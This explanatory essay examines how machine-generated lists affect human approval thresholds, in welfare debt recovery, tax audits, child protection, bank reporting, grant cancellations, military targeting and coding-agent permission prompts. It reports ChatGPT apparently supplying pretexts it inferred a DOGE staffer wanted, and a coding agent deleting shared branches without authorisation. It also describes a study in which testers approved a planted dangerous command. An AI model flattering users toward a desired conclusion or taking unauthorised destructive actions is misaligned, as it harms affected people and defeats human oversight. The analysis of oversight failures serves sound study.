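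Managers set one bar for action when they choose the cut-off, and officials apply another when they decide whether the evidence proves anything. If managers lower the cut-off but officials still insist on proof, more people go through a needless audit, though few of them get a wrong bill. The default when nobody acts also matters, because in some offices a case lapses unless an official takes it up, while in others it goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

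### Debt notices that needed no official

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Department of Human Services proposed it and launched a pilot in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023.

Software compared the incomes people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme spread the total from the tax records evenly over the period. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. Although that person had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the software would find A$1,000 unreported in each of those fortnights.

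A mismatch like this could automatically create a debt. The recipient then had to disprove it, often with payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those records itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes this as effectively reversing the burden of proof.

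By the end of 2016 the department had gone from a limited release to sending more than 20,000 notices a week (LSJ, *Crude, cruel and unlawful*). It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

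When the software raised a debt automatically, no official weighed the evidence, so officials' standards could not have slipped as the notices multiplied. The people who designed the scheme had replaced individual judgment with a rule that a mismatch was enough, even though the law required them to use actual fortnightly earnings. As a result, a notice took up none of an officer's time, and the department could send 20,000 a week. The government later said it had created thousands of permanent public service jobs to put people back into the system.

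Michigan had a comparable failure with MiDAS, software that looked for fraud in unemployment claims between 2013 and 2015. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 63,000 fraud findings from that period. Of the 40,195 the software made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part.

Human involvement may have helped, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so staff may have handled the stronger ones. In the fully automated cases, as in Robodebt, no official had to approve the accusation. In the rest, officials could have stopped the accusations, and should have stopped nearly half of them. We cannot tell from the error rate alone whether those officials accepted weak evidence or never looked at it.

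### Tax inspectors and the machine's cases

Most audit offices cannot expand like this, because every audit takes an inspector's time. This limit should make inspectors choosier as the list grows, provided they or the machine can rank the cases well.

In a test by Senegal's tax authority, inspectors chose half of the firms in the annual audit programme and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47% less tax evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption, although reducing corruption is a common argument for taking the choice away from inspectors.

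The inspectors carried out fewer of the machine's proposed audits than of their own, so they evidently did not approve everything it proposed. Perhaps they expected to find less, or preferred cases they had picked themselves. The lower yield from the machine's cases fits the first explanation, but an inspector who puts little effort into an unwelcome case will also find little. Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised the amount detected only moderately.

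Algorithms did better at another tax job in Senegal, valuing property. *Discretion versus Algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) found that they outperformed officials, whose weakness was limited knowledge, not collusion. Valuing a house is probably easier to reduce to a formula than guessing which firm is hiding income. A manager who hears that "the algorithm beats the staff" should therefore ask which task it was better at before telling staff to defer to it.

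Neither result shows what inspectors would do with a list ten times as long. The audit experiment compared two ways of choosing cases to fill the same programme.

### A risk score for child protection

A Colorado county tried giving a machine's advice to social workers, who could visit only some of the families that callers reported. Teams of about five discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator, which they did for about 30% of reports.

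*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 children in which child welfare teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for some families and not for others. The score predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history with social services but did not include the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but according to their notes they looked it up in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

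Access to the score did not increase the number of investigations, but the children seem to have fared better. Their hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which narrowly met that standard (p = 0.046). The trial found no significant change in repeat reports about the children or foster care placements, although it was too small to support much of a conclusion about placements.

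If the number of investigations stayed the same and harm fell, the teams probably chose families who had more need of a visit. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity seems to have improved while their bar for investigating stayed roughly the same. They investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could consider what the new allegation meant given that history.

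The workers had also learned in training when to disregard the score. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history might score 20, but an investigation is inappropriate if the new allegation does not describe abuse or neglect.

The score may have raised a bar for investigating Black children that had been too low. When teams didn't have the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 Black children took part, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

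The 1-to-20 scale could easily have misled people, because a score of 15 sounds alarming but meant a 14% chance of foster care. A score of 20 meant 48%. The screen displayed these percentages, yet the workers seem to have discussed only the score. It is encouraging that they still did not investigate more high-scoring children. But in this trial callers, not the machine, added families to the list, and the county's limited staff kept the number of visits down.

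In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the reports that a tool scores highest go to investigation by default, and workers have to step in to decide otherwise, according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022). In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one took extra work, so a default like Allegheny's seems more likely to lower the bar than Colorado's optional score. Such a default need not make decisions less fair, however. Grimon and Mills cite later work by Rittenhouse and colleagues that found smaller racial disparities when workers had the tool.

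### When more reports carry less information

Banks use software to pick out unusual transactions, and their staff decide which ones to report to the authorities as possible money laundering. A bank can face a large fine if it fails to report a launderer, but loses only a little staff time if it reports an innocent customer.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how banks respond to fines. When fines are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious, and the authorities can end up with more reports but less information.

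Suppose a needless report costs a bank $50, and missing a real case costs it $950 in expected fines. Under the cost rule, the bank should report any transaction with more than a 5% chance of being money laundering. If the government raises the expected fine to $9,950, that threshold drops to 0.5%.

Suppose investigators can follow up 100 reports and cannot tell from the paperwork which are sound. If banks file 100 reports and 30 are sound, the investigators find all 30. If the lower bar leads banks to file 1,000, of which 50 are sound, the banks have reported 20 more real cases, but investigators who pick 100 at random will find only about five. A bank that reported every transaction would give the authorities no information about which ones to investigate.

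In this model, as in Robodebt, the volume is high because the bar for acting is lower. The bank's staff may be as good at spotting launderers as before, and may know that most of their reports are weak. Asking them to be more careful would achieve little while the fines still give them a reason to report.

Takáts (2006), in an earlier version of the paper, found the evidence consistent with the model, but data from Italy suggest that pressure on banks can also improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections. The banks filed more reports afterwards, especially when the authorities followed an inspection with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible because Takáts warns about excessive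 fines, and a bank that has been ignoring real cases can report more of them without raising false alarms.

Online platforms face similar incentives when they find images of child sexual abuse. US law penalises a company that knowingly fails to report them but not one that reports too much. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the national tip line, received about 36 million reports in 2023. Software that recognises copies of known images can generate many sound reports, so the total does not show that platforms lowered their bar. The volume still leaves investigators with the problem in Takáts's model, because they have to work out which tips concern a child who is in danger now.

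### OpenAI's new bar for calling the police

AI companies now also decide whom to investigate or cut off based on what people type into chatbots. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The company banned the account but decided the case did not meet its criteria for telling the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

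Global News reports that the reviewers looked for "credible or imminent planning" of violence and did not find it. In a letter after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its threshold for police referrals "more flexible" several months earlier, on the advice of experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April (Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

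OpenAI openly chose to lower this bar, and nothing suggests that a growing number of flagged accounts wore its reviewers down. Employees who now refer weaker cases are following the new standard. Whether that standard is better depends on how many more users OpenAI reports and how many of them pose a real threat.

Public pressure is unlikely to produce a fair threshold for reporting users to police. According to The Logic, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". The whole country learned about the referral that OpenAI did not make. Far fewer people will hear about it if police turn up at someone's door because of a violent short story, so public pressure will tend to lower the threshold.

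### Cancelling 1,400 grants with ChatGPT's help

The clearest record of what officials did with a machine-made list comes from a lawsuit over US humanities grants. In 2025, the Trump administration ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, archives and documentaries, went through four years of grants and rated how much each promoted DEI or related causes, marking those with no connection "N/A".

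Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, then put the 1,162 "N/A" grants through ChatGPT. He pasted in a short description of each grant and asked the model to say in under 120 characters whether it related "at all" to DEI, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). He did not tell the model what he meant by DEI.

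With a question like that, almost any connection was enough for a yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise old anatomy books with paper flaps, which it said promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The federal judge's ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), suggests that the model may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them.

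Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and presumed them wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. In the end, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40.

ChatGPT's answers therefore made little difference to which grants survived. DOGE did not let the agency rescue any grant that DOGE considered related to DEI. Even if all 40 surviving grants came from the 400 or so that nobody had flagged, DOGE still cancelled about nine in ten of those. It had almost no bar for cancelling a grant, whether or not the grant had been flagged.

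The humans involved had little chance to catch mistakes, and DOGE overruled those who tried. Fox and Cavanaugh read the short descriptions in the spreadsheet but none of the grant applications. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, told Fox that the "N/A" projects were "harmless" and asked him to spare those with no DEI component, but the two men refused. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the list. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense.

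DOGE also hurried McDonald. Fox wrote that he was "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later described as a time-pressure tactic. They let McDonald suggest saving a grant only if it concerned the American Revolution or if cancelling it would reflect badly on the administration. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices and sent them under his name.

A senior official with about two decades at the agency could recall only "a couple" of earlier terminations, in cases where recipients had broken their grant terms. By that standard, the bar for cancelling a grant fell sharply within weeks. The government replied that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and reducing spending. McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them.

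The collapse is harder to blame on ChatGPT, because Cavanaugh had already sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants whose remaining money could "presumably be clawed back" on the day DOGE first met the agency's leaders. ChatGPT mainly helped DOGE present the cancellations to the agency as if somebody had examined each case. It wrote a reason for every grant it flagged, far faster than people who read the applications could have.

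### Did staff check the list of veterans' contracts?

DOGE also used AI to look for contracts to cut at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), but much less is known about what happened next. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, wrote the first version of the tool by his second day on the job. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning inessential, based mostly on the first 2,500 words or so of each. ProPublica, which obtained the code, found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

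Lavingia acknowledged the errors and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." ProPublica later reported that he and the VA's press secretary said VA staff reviewed everything on the list before deciding what to cut. The VA describes several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff.

Some staff had described a weaker process before Lavingia arrived. When DOGE singled out contracts early in 2025, staff sometimes had little time to defend them, in one case a few hours. An internal email told them to explain in 255 characters or fewer why a contract was essential. Under such a process, a contract ends unless someone can quickly argue for keeping it, whether or not a machine chose it. But these accounts do not show how staff treated the tool's list.

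The number of cancelled contracts does not show it either. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 overall, but it had announced 585 of those cuts in March 2025, after reviewing nearly 2,000 professional services contracts (ExecutiveGov, 2025). The VA had reversed an earlier round of cuts within a day of a senator's criticism, and it said the employees responsible for the contracts had taken part in the new review (The Hospitalist). Most of the 600 cancellations therefore probably did not result from the AI tool.

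ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the contracts the tool flagged were cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. If there were no others, staff rejected about 99% of the tool's suggestions and kept a high bar for cancelling contracts. But there may have been many more cancellations. Two senators who asked for an investigation said the list of cancelled contracts the VA gave them was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", ProPublica reported.

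## Have machine-made target lists changed what armies are willing to strike?

Because nobody can undo an air strike, armies put several steps between proposing a target and attacking it. They publish very little about what happens at those steps, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, unnamed officials and outside counts of the dead.

### From nomination to approval

An analyst or a machine nominates a target, such as a building, a vehicle or a person, and presents the intelligence that supports striking it. Other staff may check that intelligence, lawyers consider whether a strike would be legal, and a commander decides whether to order it. The intelligence check, called target vetting, is optional in the US military, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

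Planners choose some targets long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe the usual process for these targets. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, keeps a list that has grown over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check each target again. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel.

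Maven can help at several of these steps. It combines data from radar, satellites, drones and communications into one picture of the battlefield and helps staff choose which unit should attack and with which weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti reports that it also suggests targets and helps staff rank them. Defense One (2026) explains that Anthropic's language model Claude is one part of Maven, though some coverage treated it as a separate targeting system. Claude scans and summarises documents.

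Whoever approves a strike has to settle how sure the army must be that the target is what it seems, how important a target must be to deserve a strike, and how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The earlier cost rule covered mistaken identity and the cost of missing a target, but it left out bystanders, whom a strike may kill even when the target is genuine. With C as the cost of that harm, striking is the cheaper choice when

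p > (W + C) / (W + M)

An army loses more by letting a commander go than by letting a junior fighter go. Suppose the harm of striking the wrong person (W) is 9 and the harm to bystanders (C) is 1. If the loss from letting a genuine target go (M) is 3 for a commander, officers need to be 83% sure they have the right person. If M is 0.5 for a junior fighter, the required certainty is above 100%, so the strike can't be justified. But if an order tells officers to count the harm to bystanders as 0.2 instead of 1, they may strike the same fighter once they are 97% sure.

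The laws of war are stricter than this formula, since they forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain. But the formula still shows how an order allowing strikes on lower ranks or more harm to bystanders can add thousands of people to the list of permitted targets, even if officers check identities as carefully as before.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine could now produce 100 a day. He said the military attacked about half of the machine's targets. At that rate, it would strike as many new targets in a day as its analysts used to find in a year. These figures don't measure how strong the evidence for the targets was in either period.

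+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* describes two of Israel's targeting systems. Habsora, or "the Gospel", marks buildings that allegedly serve a military purpose. Lavender marks people who allegedly belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender listed about 37,000 people at its peak, according to the original investigation by +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, for which they interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers.

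Officers said they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. Many checked only that the person was a man. That check could remove women listed by mistake, but it could not tell male fighters from male civilians, so these officers' sensitivity among the men on the list was close to zero. The share of their strikes aimed at real fighters could therefore be little higher than Lavender's accuracy of roughly 90%.

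In the earlier example of a wrong strike, 90% accuracy would only just meet the bar, before the army counted any bystanders. But Lavender's 90% was an average, so its accuracy must have been lower for the marginal cases. As a hypothetical example, if it was correct for 95% of the 30,000 people it rated highest, a 90% average across all 37,000 would mean it was correct for only about 69% of the other 7,000.

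When officers approve nearly every name, the machine's cut-off in effect determines who becomes a target. One of the six officers said the total kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for being a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

+972 Magazine reports that military leaders also significantly lowered the criteria, including rank, for whom the army could kill in their homes, and raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Officers said in the original investigation that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes authorised hundreds for a senior target.

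These were orders, so a gradual slide in officers' standards does not explain them. According to the original investigation, the order to widen the targets also came before the long list. The army had previously reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders, and officers could build a case against each one by hand. When it decided to pursue ordinary fighters in the same way, there were far too many to examine by hand, so it turned to Lavender for names. As with the banks in Takáts's model, lowering the bar increased the volume.

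But the machine made the order workable. Without it, a general could have declared every fighter a target but would have had names and addresses for only a small share of them. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, told +972 Magazine that AI "provides a rationale to be more violent" to armies that already want to be.

One intelligence officer described some of the people on the list as "garbage targets". The army often attacked such people with unguided bombs because it did not want to use expensive ones on them. Under the formula, officers should have been especially strict about these strikes, because M is small for an unimportant target and an imprecise bomb makes C larger.

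The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that the military does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It has also said the Gospel allows precise attacks with little harm to civilians.

The bar for a strike may have dropped even if the military is right about accuracy, because an army can identify each target more reliably than before and still decide to strike less important people or to kill more bystanders in doing so. The officers' accounts, however, are weak evidence that the number of names lowered their standards. Someone who checks only that the target is a man has barely looked at the evidence, which is closer to automation bias than to knowingly accepting a weak case.

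### Could a longer list protect the standard?

Remarks by Tal Mimran, an Israeli law lecturer who has worked for his government on targeting, suggest an argument for these machines. Planners who run out of good targets may settle for weaker intelligence if their commanders still want to strike. A machine that finds more good targets would help them keep to their usual standard.

Suppose commanders want 50 strikes a day, and analysts have 30 strong candidates and 100 weak ones. Planners will have to approve 20 of the weak ones. If a machine finds another 40 strong candidates, the planners no longer need any weak ones.

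The argument holds only if commanders do not ask for more strikes once they have more targets, the machine finds strong candidates, and planners use those first. Kochavi's figures give the argument some support, since an army that attacks only half of its new targets can choose among them, though he did not say that it attacked the stronger half.

Accounts of the war that began in October 2023 are less favourable. An officer in the Lavender investigation recalled constant pressure to "bring us more targets", because the army struck them so quickly. He said lowering Lavender's cut-off produced more names. The army therefore had a much faster way to find targets but was still running short of them, because it also wanted to carry out more strikes than before.

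Mimran's argument also concerns the quality of intelligence. It does not address the rank of targets, since a machine can correctly identify thousands of people whom armies would once have considered too unimportant to bomb. The argument seems most convincing for a short campaign with a fixed number of strikes, and least convincing when commanders let the supply of targets determine how long and how widely they bomb.

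### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States struck about 1,000 targets in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day. It had struck 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a pace of roughly 400 a day after the first day. By 9 April it had struck more than 13,000, so the pace after 11 March fell to about 260 a day. Israel had conducted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, and five people familiar with the matter said its military was using Maven too.

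The totals are consistent with at least two explanations for the slowdown. Planners may have used up their pre-war list and moved on to weaker or less important targets, which took longer to find. Or they may have slowed down because they refused to accept such targets.

The Decoder reports that Maven, which uses Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as the military struck. This could mean that officers approved nearly every suggestion, but the military has not published how many they rejected, and the two figures may be loose descriptions of the same targets.

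The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military target, while news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. Some of these facilities may have passed review because officials had changed the rules. More than a dozen current and former national security staff told ProPublica that President Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Broader categories would increase the number of strikes even if machine-made target lists had no effect on anyone's judgment.

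### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the American strike killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

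In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists, whereas many people had immediately blamed AI. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the site had probably been on Central Command's list for years. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and they had either overlooked public information about the school or not added it to the database.

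*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises later findings that Bloomberg reported in September, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Walls and new entrances seem to have separated the school from the base by 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main target database. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

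The same officials also blamed overreliance on AI. Maven had recommended the site as a target, and staff used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Palantir later added functions that recheck the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies.

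The March and September accounts are compatible. Some people left an outdated entry in the database, and others trusted a machine to catch such errors when nobody had designed it to. The US military was making fatal targeting mistakes well before the Iran campaign. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls two in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

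Minab was mainly a failure of sensitivity. The officers' records described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so the target probably looked strong, and neither account suggests that officers knowingly accepted weak evidence. Officers with a much higher bar might have approved the strike too, but a recent photograph would probably have stopped it.

The standard of proof may have dropped at an earlier step, when someone decided how much checking the list needed. Investigators have not said publicly whether Central Command used the optional vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, The Decoder reports. But The New York Times (2026) reported that staff sometimes do not verify information in fast-moving situations such as the opening days of a war. If Central Command would have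 vetted a list of 100 targets but waived the check for 1,000, the length of the list lowered the standard of proof, and Minab would be an example.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and who could object to strikes, by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists examined the school before the strike. A full team might have caught the error, but with 1,000 targets to check, each person would have had 100.

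The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does not show what the person knew or had time to check. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the Pentagon's findings until after the November elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

### Somalia before and after Maven

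The closest thing to a before-and-after study concerns Somalia, where the US military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017. Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, had tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

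| Measure | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike, which is the part a lower bar could help explain.

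The rise in harm per strike is uncertain, however. The shares correspond to about 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and about 31 out of 153 after it, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. One or two very deadly strikes can also change the average number of deaths a lot. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to dismiss as chance.

The rules had also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians, according to The Intercept (2019). Donald Bolduc, a retired general who then led American special operations in Africa, said that the "burden of proof" for whom the military could target had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command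 approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

Bolduc's description closely fits a lower bar, but it concerns a White House decision, not the effect of a longer list. Looser rules can also make their effects harder to measure. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that when the military accepts less evidence that someone is a combatant, it may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants. The official yield could then stay high while the real yield fell. Airwars avoids part of this problem by keeping its own count.

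The timing of the increase could separate the effect of the looser rules from that of Maven. The looser rules took effect during the "before" period and applied in roughly nine of its 24 months. If they drove the increase, monthly strikes and civilian deaths should have started to rise in the spring of 2017. If Maven mattered more, the change should have come after December, mainly in strikes that used it. The two-year totals cannot show which happened because they combine months under the old and new rules.

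Early versions of Maven were not very accurate either. In unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, they detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time, and at times less than 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the system on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. In later Pentagon data, Maven's overall accuracy was about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Military Times.

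A poor detector does not necessarily cause bad strikes, since people can reject its false detections. But it lowers the base rate, so officers need to be stricter. In Somalia, they may have had little reason to be. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. Officers who expect few consequences from a wrong strike will treat W as small, however much the strike harms the people it hits.

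Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The comparison does not show that Maven increased harm either, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with others.

### Which records would settle the question?

According to Airwars, the Pentagon first publicly linked particular strikes to Maven in February 2024, after it had attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Even a complete list of such strikes would include only the targets that officers approved. To find out whether their standard for approval has changed, researchers would also need the nominations that officers rejected.

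For each nomination, the record should include who or what proposed the target, the evidence available at the time, the machine's score, the expected number of civilian deaths, how long each reviewer spent on it and what they decided. It should also include the exact rules in force that day. Armies that use a score like Lavender's would have to provide the date and reason for every change to the cut-off.

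A person's signature approving the strike would add little, since that person may have lacked the time or information to object. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 extended this concern beyond weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Existing efforts to regulate such weapons may miss this problem, since the UN definition used in treaty talks in November 2026 covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which excludes Maven.

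If researchers had full records, the most informative comparison would probably involve targets that human analysts found, because a longer machine-made list does not change the evidence in an analyst's file. If officers approved weaker analysts' files on days when the machine produced hundreds of nominations than on days when it produced a few, and their orders stayed the same, the number of nominations would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to compare days of similar fighting, because officers may also accept more risk when their own troops are in danger.

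If approvals instead changed on the day of a new order and then stayed level as the list grew, the order would be the better explanation. Testing this for Gaza means comparing files from before and after each change to the rules on rank and civilian deaths, and checking whether officers became more lenient between changes. For Minab, the record should show whether anyone requested vetting, and whether Central Command had vetted similar targets when its lists were shorter.

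Whether each target was sound is the hardest thing to find out. An army may investigate a strike after someone reports dead civilians, but it rarely learns whether a person it decided not to strike was a fighter. Captured documents and later intelligence could show this for some rejected targets. Without this information, researchers could still see whether officers had begun to accept less evidence, but they could not calculate how many sound targets the old standard had excluded.

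## What happens when coding agents ask people to approve hundreds of actions?

Coding agents, AI programs that write and change software on a person's instructions, have produced unusually direct evidence of how people treat a long series of proposals. Software companies can log every action a user approves or refuses, whereas armies rarely publish the targets they reject. The companies can also insert a dangerous action and count how many people stop it.

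Coding agents propose actions of very different sizes. Before starting work, an agent may present a plan in ordinary language for what it will build or change. While working, it proposes file edits and commands that run a test, install a package or delete a folder. When it has finished, it may submit a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a shared project. The maintainers, who run the project, decide whether to merge the changes into it.

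Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most commands are harmless, but a few can do irreversible damage. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user told the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Such a command can be unsound even if it works, because the user never authorised it.

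### Do users notice a dangerous command?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented but only 3% of its permission prompts. An earlier company figure for prompts was 7%. Users may have become laxer, but the agent may also have improved, or the mix of commands that needed a prompt may have changed.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

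The experiment avoids the main weakness of the 97% approval rate, because the right answer to the planted prompt was always no. But it does not show whether the later testers had lowered their bar or stopped reading. To tell, we would need to know how often they approved safe commands, which Anthropic did not report. If testers approved 97% of safe commands throughout, they became worse at telling safe commands from unsafe ones. If that share rose to about 99.5%, a lower bar alone could explain the change.

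### Did the number of prompts make testers careless?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at a random point or what determined the length of each session. Without random placement, the late group may have included more people who click quickly, because they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read each one. Even with random placement, testers who had seen 50 prompts had also been working longer, so ordinary tiredness could explain some of the difference.

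Most of the problem was there from the start of the session. About 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it, compared with 86% of all testers. They may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work, but the study did not test this.

The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. A developer whose company could lose its customer database has more reason to read a prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many developers would stop the same command at work, and could be too high or too low.

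### Why do users reject plans but not commands?

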